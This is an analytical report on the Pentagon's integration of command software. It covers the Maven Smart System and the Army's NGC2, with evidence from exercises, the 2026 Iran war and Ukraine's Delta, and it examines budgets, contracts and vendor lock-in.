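| April 2027 | Start a trial of AI for classifying information | Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg | Ordered in October |
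| End of fiscal 2027 | Consolidate command software "onto a single pane of glass" | Pentagon budget officials | MSS is widespread, but older systems remain |
| End of fiscal 2027 | Equip I Corps and the 7th Infantry Division with NGC2, and add to the 25th's equipment | US Army | I Corps was due to get its first applications in September |
| 2027 | Link hundreds of crewed and uncrewed vessels, with help from Project Overmatch | US Navy | Little public information |
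| End of fiscal 2032 | Put all of NGC2 into 11 divisions and four corps | US Army | Target is tentative |
| No date | Extend MSS to more than three million users | Pentagon AI office | More than 100,000 users |

The fiscal 2027 target for command software has the nearest deadline of the large targets. But the budget language that DefenseScoop quoted doesn't list any system that must be shut down, so officials could declare success with the old programs still running.

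The Army's target covers 15 units, and GAO's August 2026 audit gives an idea of the pace. If the Army keeps to its plans, the 4th, 25th and 7th Infantry Divisions and I Corps will have NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2027. That leaves eight divisions and three corps for the following five years. When officials described NGC2's annual costs in February 2026, they assumed the Army would equip two units a year. At that rate it would equip ten of the remaining 11 units in those five years and miss the target by one, even without delays.

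The cost is less certain. GAO counted about $3.3 billion in the fiscal 2026 request, with nearly nine-tenths of it for radios, satellite links, computers and other infrastructure. Only $355 million was for the data and application layers, which matter most to the forecasts about merging tools. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division cost more than $1 billion. At that price, equipping 11 divisions would cost at least $11 billion, not counting the corps, replacements and upkeep, although armored divisions will probably cost more than airborne ones.

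The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on the missing schedule and lifetime cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army's battlefield network modernization plans*. But it said the Army had already produced a schedule naming units by year, and that the Army's cost specialists were checking an estimate. The projections assume that NGC2 "remains fully resourced". GAO wants the fiscal 2028 budget request to include an initial lifetime cost estimate, which will show how firm these plans are.

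With NGC2, the Army has avoided several of the mistakes it made with FCS by buying mostly commercial equipment, testing it with soldiers and changing its requirements as it learns. But the Army also began FCS without a realistic cost estimate, and NGC2's schedule has no slack. The Army is therefore more likely to equip most of the 15 units by September 2032 than all of them.

### A question that can be scored

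The "single pane of glass" needs a measurable threshold before anyone can judge the forecast. One version would be:

> Between October 1, 2026 and September 30, 2027, will US combatant commands shut down at least three command-and-control systems because the Maven Smart System has taken over their work?

The answer is yes if, by December 31, 2027, the Pentagon, its inspector general or GAO publicly names three such systems and confirms that staff can no longer use them. Older software that still runs behind an MSS display does not count, nor does a general statement that MSS has "replaced" several tools. Three is half the lowest figure in Stanley's "six, eight, ten", so the threshold is low if his description is right.

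The question's wording favors a no, because commands may retire systems without announcing it. A yes would therefore be strong evidence for consolidation, stronger than a no would be against it. European Command's old operational picture is the clearest public candidate for retirement. A reasonable starting estimate for a yes is about 15 percent, which should rise quickly if European Command confirms before the summer of 2027 that it has switched off its old system.

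## What exercises and wars have shown so far

Counting retired systems would show whether commands depend on MSS, but not whether it helps them fight. The public evidence on whether it helps comes from a series of US Army exercises, one large air war and a few field tests. Most of the figures come from the people who run the systems. Some figures are for targets that a staff looked at, and others are for targets that forces hit.

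### Scarlet Dragon

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began the Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020 and used them to develop MSS. Soldiers practice every step from finding a possible target to firing at it, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds. Engineers work beside them and produce a new version of the software about every 90 days.

The best-known result comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). It reported that a cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had matched the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Such cells deal with targets that appear suddenly, and the 2003 one has a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one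 development exercise. CSIS places the corps's result in the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while CSET now dates it to 2022, citing its own analysis with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

The hundredfold cut in staff, from 2,000 people to 20, is the strongest public evidence that integration saves labor, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. The 2003 cell faced a real enemy, and the corps had the benefit of twenty more years of progress in satellites, radios and digital maps. The head counts may not match either, because the 2,000 could include people who supported the cell from outside, while the 20 leave out engineers from the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. If better satellites and networks alone would have let 200 people do the job, the software would account for a tenfold cut, which is still large. Separating the two effects would require running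 the same exercise with modern equipment but without MSS. The published comparison covers workload and staffing but not how often either cell chose the wrong target.

In the first exercise of the series, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open in commercial satellite imagery, and the system passed its position to a Marine missile unit. Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, told a 2024 conference that this handover had taken 743 minutes and by then took less than one, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The 743 minutes come from a first attempt that CSET says did not go especially well, so almost any later version would have looked much faster. Both times also cover only the transfer of data. Steps before and after it, such as checking that the object really is a tank, take additional time.

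Soldiers in the exercises also noticed that one algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, though it still worked. They improved it with the developers' help, which Probasco rightly presents as a success for the corps' way of working. But a unit that can't reach its developers would have to fight with the weaker version.

### From 55 targets a day to 5,000

During one real operation, the corps' targeting team processed 55 targets a day, by the corps' own count. Officials told GAO that they believed more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000, but they gave no date, and GAO did not test the claim.

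The corps has also set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, but that includes decisions to dismiss a target. A staff that rejects 990 candidates and attacks ten in an hour has met the goal. Each of the 55 targets may have taken much more work than a quick dismissal, so the goal of 1,000 decisions is not necessarily more ambitious.

Central Command told GAO that, after adopting tools from the Pentagon AI office's experiments, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. GAO reported this as the command's own claim and gave no starting number. The increase could have been from 5 to 50 or from 100 to 1,000, which would have very different implications for a large war. The figure also describes capacity, and being able to handle 1,000 targets a day doesn't mean that 1,000 worthwhile targets exist.

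### The first day of the Iran war

The largest figure so far comes from the war with Iran, in which US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the 24 hours after the campaign began on February 28, 2026. CSIS says MSS helped them do this and calls the total a tenfold increase on what was possible before MSS, but it again gives no figure for the earlier period.

Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the first 24 hours "nearly double the scale" in a video that Israel National News quoted. Other reports of the video identify the comparison as the opening strikes on Iraq in 2003. If Cooper was counting targets, American forces hit more than 500 in a day in 2003 without MSS. In that case, the tenfold claim can be true only if it refers to something narrower, such as the number of new targets that a staff can find, check and approve within a day.

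Much of the first day's work was done long in advance. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the operation was the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against this set of targets. According to his briefing, which appears in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), cyber and space units disrupted Iran's sensors and communications before anyone fired. More than 100 aircraft then took off in a single wave, while ships launched Tomahawk missiles and ground units fired long-range weapons. The United States had spent 30 days moving those forces into position. Planners may have used MSS in the months before the war, and it may have improved the target list, but nobody has published how many of the 1,000 targets staff found or approved after the war began.

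The daily rate fell quickly afterwards.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 100 hours | Just under 1,000 | Roughly 300 |
| After three weeks | Not given as a total | 300 to 500 |
| Whole 38-day campaign | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

The figure for the period after three weeks is CSIS's, which Al-Monitor (2026) relayed. The others rest on official counts.

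One would expect this pattern from a prepared list followed by slower work on new, moving or damaged targets. It also suggests that software was not the main limit on the campaign. According to GZERO Media's (2026) summary of the journalist Katrina Manson's account, MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. US forces struck about 340 a day, roughly a third of the older capacity. But some processed targets may be rejected, and if staff discarded 13 candidates for every one they attacked, they would have needed nearly all the newer capacity. The Pentagon has not released the ratio of candidates to strikes, which would settle the question.

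### What officials say MSS did

Officials agree that commanders relied on the Maven Smart System (MSS). "Operation Epic Fury leveraged Palantir's Maven Smart System" to conduct strikes across the whole area of fighting, Cameron Stanley said in May, using the American name for the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that MSS identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, unnamed sources told the Washington Post that MSS with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Cooper said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds but did not name the tools, DefenseScoop noted.

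The most precise figures, which a Pentagon spokesperson gave Breaking Defense for *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), measure usage. Use of MSS rose 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones from one month to the next. Peak daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, rose 4,425 percent and at one point reached about 20 billion.

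If 50,000 people had used the system that day, twenty billion tokens would average 400,000 each, more than Breaking Defense's estimate for someone who writes code with AI all day. People probably didn't type most of this, since an assistant that rereads a long file for every question can use up tokens quickly, as can software that scans incoming reports automatically. The figures show that staff relied heavily on the language models in wartime, which is evidence that the models weren't just for show, but they don't measure whether decisions improved. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of results, and both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how the system had performed.

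The clearest example of saved work comes from logistics. Transportation Command put data specialists on the floor of its operations center, and they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. Ryan Samuelson, the command's data chief, told Vincent that one tool could summarize the last 24 hours of aircraft movements, cargo and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. Another searched State Department cables for anything that might restrict flights or access to bases. The team connected all the apps to MSS, so the command didn't end up with dozens of isolated programs. The time comparison is Samuelson's own, and he didn't say how often the summaries were wrong, but it covers a specific task before and after the change, which the targeting figures don't.

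The strike totals do not measure accuracy. The first day's targets included a school in Minab, where more than 170 people died. The totals also do not measure military effect, since a radar, an empty barracks and a missile factory can each count as one target. Iran kept firing throughout the campaign. US forces had defended against more than 8,500 Iranian munitions and drones by the time the ceasefire began on April 7, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

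### Weapons ran short

The 2026 war exposed a gap between finding targets and planning what to hit them with. Caine had warned President Trump beforehand that American weapons stocks could not sustain a long conflict, the Inquirer reported. In the summer of 2025, the United States had already used more than a quarter of its interceptors for THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. The Biden administration's strikes on the Houthis in Yemen had also used at least 135 long-range Tomahawk missiles, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. The 2026 war then depleted key weapons much faster, the Inquirer reported.

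The effects continued after the fighting stopped. The Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and in July a shortage of interceptors reportedly led Trump to call off a major attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). In November, as Trump considered resuming the war, Park still judged a few types of munitions to be critically short (*Munition Inventories*, 2026).

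The 90-day picture of munitions that Stanley wants, as Defense One reported, is a response to this. A targeting screen shows which weapons can reach a target now, but not how long they will last. If a command has 900 missiles of one type, fires 20 a day and receives five, its stock falls by 15 a day and runs out on day 60. A planner would not see that shortage in today's count, but with a 90-day picture could switch some targets to a cheaper bomb in the first week.

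Even simple counts of munitions used can be hard to compare. Cooper said US forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in under 100 hours. Caine said they had delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance in the first two days. Cooper and Caine may have been counting different categories, such as only large guided weapons versus every round. A forecast of stocks would need to use one definition of a munition throughout.

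CSET warns that artillery units using the XVIII Airborne Corps' software to speed up targeting will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. It studied how AI could help with resupply and found that the main obstacle was access to data, because individual units keep much of what planners need in slides or in spreadsheets they designed themselves. This supports the forecast that military AI tools will stay fragmented, since the problem exists even in the army that has gone furthest in integrating its targeting.

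Better software would not have solved everything, because Caine already knew about the shortage and had told the president, who went to war anyway. An integrated view of munitions could have added detail about when particular weapons would run out.

### Favorable conditions in Iran

The Iran war was a poor test of how well MSS works on a broken network. US cyber and space units attacked Iran's communications before the first strikes, and most of the staff who used MSS worked in headquarters with strong connections. Iran did damage at least a dozen US and allied radars and satellite terminals, according to RUSI. Command software depends on this equipment, and the damage made interception less efficient. Those losses are a different problem from losing MSS itself, but the shared picture loses detail with every sensor that stops reporting.

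A war against China or Russia would probably involve jamming, hacking and attacks on satellites from the start. MSS relies heavily on the cloud, whereas the Army designed NGC2 partly for that kind of war, so NGC2's field tests are more relevant to it than the 13,000 strikes.

### NGC2 in the field

The 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2 every month from August 2025 to March 2026 in a series called Ivy Sting. After an event in January and February, the Army's own evaluators found that the network had shared data with other services and foreign partners and that the infrastructure had met the software's demands. According to GAO, they also judged the communications resilient and effective, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". Calling them resilient was premature, because a network that works without being fully stressed may fail under attack. The evaluators left it to later events to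 simulate poor or missing connections between the data layer and the cloud, and to profile how the system would survive new threats.

The larger test, Project Convergence Capstone 6, took place in the summer of 2026. GAO describes it as an assessment of the division's prototype, together with subordinate units, under combat-like conditions. The Army invited Axios and other outlets to watch at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, where the division had spent a week in a simulated battle across 1,000 square miles. Soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings, and commanders coordinated through the same software.

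Connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "ready but not done". Reporters on an arranged visit can establish that these things happened, but not how often or how long units took to recover. The whiteboards show that some soldiers weren't yet willing to depend on the tablets, though this isn't necessarily a bad sign, since any sensible unit keeps a backup.

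The tests have also led to improvements. An earlier version made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles, so commanders got the vendors to change it to a single login. In trials of the Army's interim network, which came before NGC2, soldiers learned that commercial equipment needed strengthening and waterproofing for mud and dense forest. Jamming is a more serious problem, but a password that takes a minute to enter can also stop a soldier from using the network.

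### The security warning and the fixes

In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer warned in an internal memo that an early NGC2 prototype should be treated as very high risk because an adversary might get in and stay undetected. The prototype let any authorized user reach all its applications and data, regardless of clearance, and the Army could not properly monitor what users were doing. Security staff had not finished examining the applications from outside companies, and a scan of one found 25 serious flaws in its code.

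These faults are especially dangerous in an integrated system, so access control matters more there. An intruder who breaks into a standalone fuel-planning program may get only fuel data. If the same program sits on a shared data layer with no effective limits on access, the intruder may also see where every unit is.

The Army said in October 2025 that it had dealt with the main problems, and Anduril, which led the prototype team, called the memo an outdated snapshot. By the summer of 2026 there was more evidence to support those assurances. The Army official in charge of modernizing command systems says every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the network. Army Cyber Command has tested the defenses over the past year and given its findings to the developers. In recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in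 one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

That last event is the best evidence that the fixes have some effect, because it happened in actual use. But it is only one known incident, and a successful intrusion could have gone unnoticed. Army leaders told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which is hard to reconcile with the memo. More accurately, the Army found serious flaws in a prototype early and then set up a routine for finding others.

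### Working with a weak connection

Engineers can prepare software for a lost connection by keeping a copy of the most important data on local devices. A tablet might hold maps, the unit's orders and the last known positions of vehicles within 50 kilometers. It stores new reports while it's offline and sends them when a link returns, starting with the urgent ones. NGC2 partly follows this approach, since its infrastructure has to work without the cloud. The Army has also bought terminals for low-orbit satellites and antennas that small tethered drones lift to extend radio range. For MSS users, the Pentagon proposes to address lost connections with the browser-based command center in its fiscal 2027 request.

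Local copies can be hard to reconcile after a lost link. Suppose a patrol loses its link at noon with a launcher truck marked on its tablets. Another unit destroys the truck at 12:20, and the patrol reports a similar truck nearby at 12:30. When the link returns at 12:40, the software has to determine whether the new report describes a second launcher or a mistaken sighting of the wreck. Merging the records may remove a working launcher from the map, while keeping both may lead a commander to send an aircraft to attack a wreck. A person can often resolve one such case by radio, but a division that reconnects after six hours may have hundreds.

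Large language models usually run in data centers, so a unit without a connection has to run a smaller model on its own hardware or go without. Vision models that run on a drone or a vehicle can keep working, but they may not get updates when the weather or the enemy's camouflage changes. The summer's field test offers little evidence of how well soldiers would manage with the tools that remain.

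### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine has used an integrated system, Delta, through years of heavy jamming. Volunteers from Aerorozvidka, a group that began flying reconnaissance drones after Russia's first invasion in 2014, built the early versions, and the Defence Ministry later took over the project. Units were already using Delta when the government formally approved it for the armed forces in February 2023. In August 2025 the ministry announced that it had introduced Delta at all levels of the defence forces.

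Delta started as a shared map. Users open it in a browser on a laptop, tablet or phone and see enemy and friendly positions from drones, satellites, sensors and other units. Developers then added tools for particular jobs. Vezha carries live drone video to headquarters and uses AI to help people spot equipment in it, Mission Control manages drone flight plans, and Target Hub follows targets through to a strike. The system also has a secure messenger.

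A drone crew that finds a launcher can stream the video through Vezha to an analyst elsewhere. The analyst marks the launcher on the map, a headquarters assigns a strike drone, and the reconnaissance crew stays to film the result. Other drone units can see the planned flights, which helps them avoid jamming or shooting at friendly aircraft. On the five-level integration scale, Delta provides a shared picture and linked workflows, with AI help at some steps.

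Delta has not absorbed every other tool. Artillery crews also use Kropyva, a separate tablet application developed by volunteers that calculates firing data and remains useful offline. This separation helps when communications are jammed, because a battery that loses contact with headquarters can still aim at a target that an observer calls in by radio.

Jamming affects Delta indirectly. Russian units jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot every day, and when they succeed, the crew has no new video to share. Delta keeps running, but its map of that sector becomes outdated. Crews respond by changing frequencies or, more recently, by flying drones that trail a long fiber-optic cable. The pilot's connection to Delta often goes through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, whose signals are harder to jam than ordinary radio.

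Ukraine made Delta more dependent on outside connections when it allowed the system to run on cloud servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. In July 2025 Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that the service had gone down along the entire front and that units had flown combat missions without relaying video. Without the video, units were less able to see one another's work. A fault at one company caused the outage, rather than Russian jamming, so even a link that an enemy can't easily jam may be a single point of failure.

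Attackers have also targeted Delta's users. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that someone had used a compromised Defence Ministry email account to tell Delta users to update their security certificates. Links in the messages led to malware that stole files and passwords. The attackers imitated a routine maintenance notice and did not need to break Delta's encryption. Such a notice becomes more useful to an enemy as more people work in one system.

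Ukraine's Delta system is good evidence that an integrated battlefield picture can survive jamming in war and stay useful enough that soldiers keep using it. It is weaker evidence that military tools will merge into one platform, since crews hold on to simpler tools that work alone. Ukraine's conditions also may not apply elsewhere. Its front has moved slowly for much of the war, which gives units time to set up terminals, and it fights on its own territory as one national force. An American corps crossing the Pacific with allies would have neither advantage and would probably face an enemy better able to attack satellites.

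### The test that would settle it

An exercise could answer most of the open questions if the Army gave up some control over it. Two division staffs of equal experience would search the same training area, one using NGC2 connected to MSS and the other using modern radios, satellites and maps with separate programs. After three days they would swap systems, so that a better staff couldn't decide the result. Because both staffs would have modern equipment, the exercise would avoid the main weakness of the comparison with 2003, in which the equipment changed along with the software.

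Independent organizers would place 200 objects in the area for each run, perhaps 120 real targets, 50 decoys and 30 civilian vehicles, and keep the list secret. They would record how long each staff took and how many real targets, decoys and civilian vehicles it approved. With 200 objects, a gap between 80 and 90 percent correct would be unlikely to arise by chance, though a few repeat runs would help because one bad hour can affect many objects.

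An opposing team would then attack the network without telling either staff when. It would jam radios, cut the cloud connection for six hours, and use a stolen account to insert false launchers into the shared data. Each staff should also plan its munitions for 90 days, and the organizers should reduce deliveries partway through.

If the productivity claims are right, the integrated staff should easily beat the staff with separate tools while everything is connected. During the six hours without the cloud, it needs only to do about as well as the other staff, and to clear up conflicting records soon after the link returns. If it falls far behind, commanders would have a strong reason to keep the older programs, and the forecast of a single platform would have to exclude units near the front. The most important test is how the integrated staff handles the false launchers. If it approves a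 strike on one because it appeared on everyone's screen, that would show that integration can spread enemy deception faster than separate tools could.

The Army planned to continue testing NGC2 until November 2026, and MSS was due to make its large-scale Pacific debut in late 2026 at Yama Sakura, a command-post exercise with Japan. Both could include parts of this test. A command-post exercise would suit the parts with the false launchers and the munitions plan, but the jamming needs soldiers and radios in the field.

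## Whether budgets, contracts and leadership will hold

The Pentagon rents MSS, so however well the software does in an exercise, commands can use it only while Congress provides the money, a contract is in force and some office manages the money and the contract. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary tried to make all three permanent. But by late November, the Senate's defense spending bill was still a committee draft and the Pentagon would not say who was running the program.

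### What a program of record changes

A new military tool often begins as an experiment, paid for with whatever money an office can find that year. A program of record has its own budget line and a place in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's five-year plan for spending and forces. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that this status puts MSS "in as permanent a position as a program can get". The Pentagon can still cancel large programs, as it did with Future Combat Systems after the Army had spent about $18 billion.

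Emelia Probasco of CSET thinks program-of-record status mainly affects the armed services. She said they don't normally start organizing training, maintenance and staff for a tool until it has that status, which is why MSS had gone without formal training and had run short of computing power. This supports the forecast that one platform will absorb the rest, because a service that has trained its officers on MSS and budgeted for its upkeep has a reason to stop paying for the older system.

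Palantir said in 2024 that Project Maven had already become a program of record in 2023 at NGA, the imagery agency. When DefenseScoop asked how the 2026 change differed, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

### The memo of March 9

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg's memo gave officials nearly two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September 2026, DefenseScoop reported. NGA was to hand over the administration, oversight and support of MSS to a program office inside the AI office. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was to replace NGA in deciding whether the system is secure enough to run on military networks. All MSS contracts were to move to an existing agreement between the Army and Palantir.

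Feinberg also asked Michael for a plan to speed up CJADC2, including whether one manager should oversee the whole effort and whether MSS should move permanently into that manager's office. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that such a manager would provide accountability that had been missing. But the official worried about Palantir trying to make MSS the "platform of platforms", which "would lock them in for a decade."

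Probasco called the timeline aggressive for a program that had grown so fast. The memo allowed Michael's office to change the dates if a task threatened to disrupt service to troops.

The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it met the deadline. In early August, less than two months before the deadline, an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command and control, according to DefenseScoop. In late November, Vincent described the memo as a directive to turn MSS into a program of record but did not report that the work was finished. Budget documents describe a program of record and plan its spending through 2031, but the handover from NGA and the transfer of contracts are harder to see from outside. Most likely, MSS has the status on paper while some of the tasks remain unfinished.

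### An eightfold increase

The money for MSS comes from a budget program called Mission Command Applications. DefenseScoop found these figures in the Pentagon's documents:

| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million | Planned spending |
| 2026 | More than $240 million | Planned spending |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion | Requested from Congress |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion each year | Planned requests |

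More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would expand access to MSS, and $60 million would pay for the browser-based command center for troops with weak connections. The program also covers cloud computing, outside companies' applications, and engineers to connect new data sources. The plan totals at least $9.6 billion over the five years from 2027.

The planned budget grows roughly eightfold from 2026 to 2027, while the number of users only doubled between January and September 2026, so the Pentagon is evidently paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. Spread over 100,000 users, $1.5 billion is $15,000 each, and over the three million that Stanley wants to reach, it is $500 each. Because the planned budget stays roughly flat after 2027, it can cover three million people only if the cost per user falls steeply, as it might under a fee for the whole department.

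The 2027 request puts the most money behind MSS but doesn't defund the alternatives. The Air Force is still funding its own battle network, and the Army is paying for NGC2. This is consistent with a department that has not fully decided between them.

### What Congress has done with the request

Four congressional committees shape the defense budget. The two armed services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act, a policy bill that authorizes programs, and the two appropriations committees write the bill that provides the money. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four had finished their versions by August, and the Senate appropriators came last.

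House appropriators approved their bill in June. According to the House Appropriations Committee, it requires open systems and includes $140.1 million for an office that works on mission engineering and integration and $92.7 million for interoperability in acquisition. The two amounts total less than a sixth of what the Pentagon wants for MSS access alone.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills on November 16. Its *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) is marked as a draft for the committee to use in preparing for markup, the session where members amend a bill. The committee recommended about $1.07 trillion, within $26 million of the president's request for the accounts in the bill. That total shows no general hostility to the Pentagon's plans, but a committee can match the total request and still cut any one program deeply.

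The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding among its opening priorities, but not command software. The Iran war, which made the best case for MSS, also depleted weapons stocks, and replacing them now competes with MSS for money. The bill provides $47.2 billion for munitions, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, about 30 times the request for MSS access. The MSS request is small enough that it could pass almost unnoticed, or a committee looking for savings could trim it with little resistance.

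Congress has not yet decided on the $1.5 billion, and none of these totals shows how much either chamber would give MSS. That amount depends on line-by-line funding tables, and it becomes binding only when both chambers pass the same bill and the president signs it.

The policy bill was also unfinished. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in early September that Congress had not passed it, and the Senate appropriators' November summary still cited it by its Senate bill number. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), both the House and Senate versions would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. Such rights generally let the government use what a contractor delivers for its own work and share it with other contractors doing that work. The Senate's version is narrower and doesn't address how the rights would apply to commercial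 suppliers such as Palantir. MSS is a commercial product, so the final wording could decide whether the rule applies to it.

### The cost of a late budget

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, more than six weeks before the Senate committee released its bill. When Congress is late in passing spending bills, the government usually runs on a continuing resolution, which holds most programs near the previous year's rate of spending. For Mission Command Applications, the 2026 rate is about $20 million a month, while the 2027 request averages about $167 million. Six months at the old rate would provide about $120 million instead of $1 billion, unless Congress made an exception.

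Another full-year continuing resolution has become a serious risk. Fiscal 2025 was the first time the military spent an entire year under one, according to the Senate committee's statement. In a repeat, the Pentagon could keep paying for the accounts it already has but couldn't carry out the planned expansion. It would probably miss its goal of a single pane of glass by September 2027 for lack of money, even if the software were good.

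The administration asked for part of the defense budget as one-time funding outside the annual bills. A continuing resolution doesn't extend one-time funding. The Senate committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier one-time package almost a year after it became law, and it moved nearly $69 billion from one-time to annual funding. It's unclear from DefenseScoop's account of the MSS request which kind of funding it was.

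### From $480 million to a $10 billion agreement

The Army signed the main MSS contract with Palantir in May 2024. It was worth up to $480 million over five years, Albon reported. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, saying it expected more demand.

A contract's ceiling limits what the Pentagon may order but doesn't oblige it to spend anything. The Pentagon spends the money through individual orders, some of them small. In January 2026, the Army placed an MSS order worth up to $3.2 million, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. The Army did not hold a competition because it believed only one company could supply the product.

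The 2027 request for MSS access alone exceeds even the higher ceiling, which helps explain why Feinberg ordered the contracts moved to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. The Army signed that agreement in August 2025 to speed up deliveries and stop paying fees to resellers. It runs for up to ten years, is worth up to $10 billion and replaced 75 separate contracts, according to Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*.

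The agreement could reach its spending ceiling well before 2035. If the Pentagon spent $1.5 billion a year on MSS from 2027 to 2031, it would use $7.5 billion, three-quarters of the total, before counting the Army's other work with Palantir. The $1.5 billion is only illustrative, because the Pentagon hasn't published the MSS share of its later budgets. Officials may have to raise the ceiling or write a new contract, and either would be a chance to invite competitors.

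Pentagon leaders have shown little sign of wanting one. In a draft memo dated August 4, Feinberg told officials to find up to $244 million for Palantir's services through March 2027, and to look for more through 2028. Feinberg cited Palantir's work on finding delays in producing and maintaining munitions, Jamison reported, but the memo does not name the programs the money would support. It also omits the justification that the rules require for work without competition, according to *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026). The memo drew on a program Feinberg had started to bring business executives into defense procurement, according to *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026).

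Feinberg's support is valuable, but he will probably leave with the administration in January 2029 at the latest, more than two years before the five-year spending plan ends. Burger also said that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is very close to the vice president. She offered no evidence that Palantir's political ties influenced the decision on MSS, but a successor to Feinberg who distrusted those ties might be more skeptical of the contract.

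### How lock-in builds up under a license

Vendor lock-in means a customer can't change supplier without large costs, rework or loss of capability. The officials who told GAO they feared lock-in had seen how the AI office was using one contractor's AI software in its experiments. GAO did not name the software, but MSS fits the description, and the office used MSS in those experiments.

No single decision locks a customer in. It happens gradually, through steps that each make sense at the time.

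1. **Data.** A command connects its sources to the platform. The government still owns the records, but engineers have translated them into the platform's ontology, which also holds the links between them, such as which launcher belongs to which unit. A rival might receive a complete export of the records and still have to rebuild those links.
2. **Workflows.** Staff then build strike requests, reports and approval steps inside the platform. Many of these exist nowhere else, because the command has stopped using the old forms.
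3. **Training.** Giving 100,000 users the equivalent of the Army's eight-hour operator course on a different product would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of one person's working time, before anyone became as quick as they had been.
4. **Outside applications.** Other companies write tools that run on the platform. If the customer leaves, those companies have to rewrite their tools, and some won't.
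5. **Security approval.** A rival needs permission to operate on military networks. Stanley told Defense One that the path from a public call for proposals to that permission "could be 18 months". The incumbent already has it.

A customer that licenses its software generally loses the right to use it when the license ends, so it has to finish moving to a replacement before then or renew on the seller's terms. If it owned the software, it could keep running an old version while it looked for a replacement.

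The cost of changing suppliers affects how much the current one can charge. Suppose a command would have to spend $150 million to move to a rival. Over five years, its current supplier could charge up to $30 million a year more than the rival before moving paid for itself. If better interfaces cut the cost of moving to $40 million, the current supplier could charge only $8 million a year more. The command benefits from this lower limit even if it never moves. GAO has found that lock-in can significantly increase license costs.

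### The case for licenses

Stanley responds that owning software has its own costs. With a license, he said, the supplier handles development and the Pentagon can "iterate inside of that license period". He said the department used to be "standoffish" about renting software, and he thinks it should adopt commercial products and customize them with its own data. He also said newer buying methods had cut the time to choose a vendor from months to less than ten days.

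The history of military software offers a good argument against the Defense Department insisting on owning everything it uses. The Army's attempt to build its own network for Future Combat Systems was cancelled, while the Maven Smart System (MSS) reached more than 100,000 users within two and a half years of its first production contract. Insisting on ownership might avoid vendor lock-in but leave the department without a useful system.

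The second part of the defense is that the interfaces are open. Palantir said in 2024 that it would integrate other companies' AI into MSS, along with any new sensor or tool the government bought and wanted there, Albon reported. The AI office told GAO that its work to improve interfaces among vendors had succeeded. The Pentagon also showed that it was willing to replace an important component when it removed Claude in 2026.

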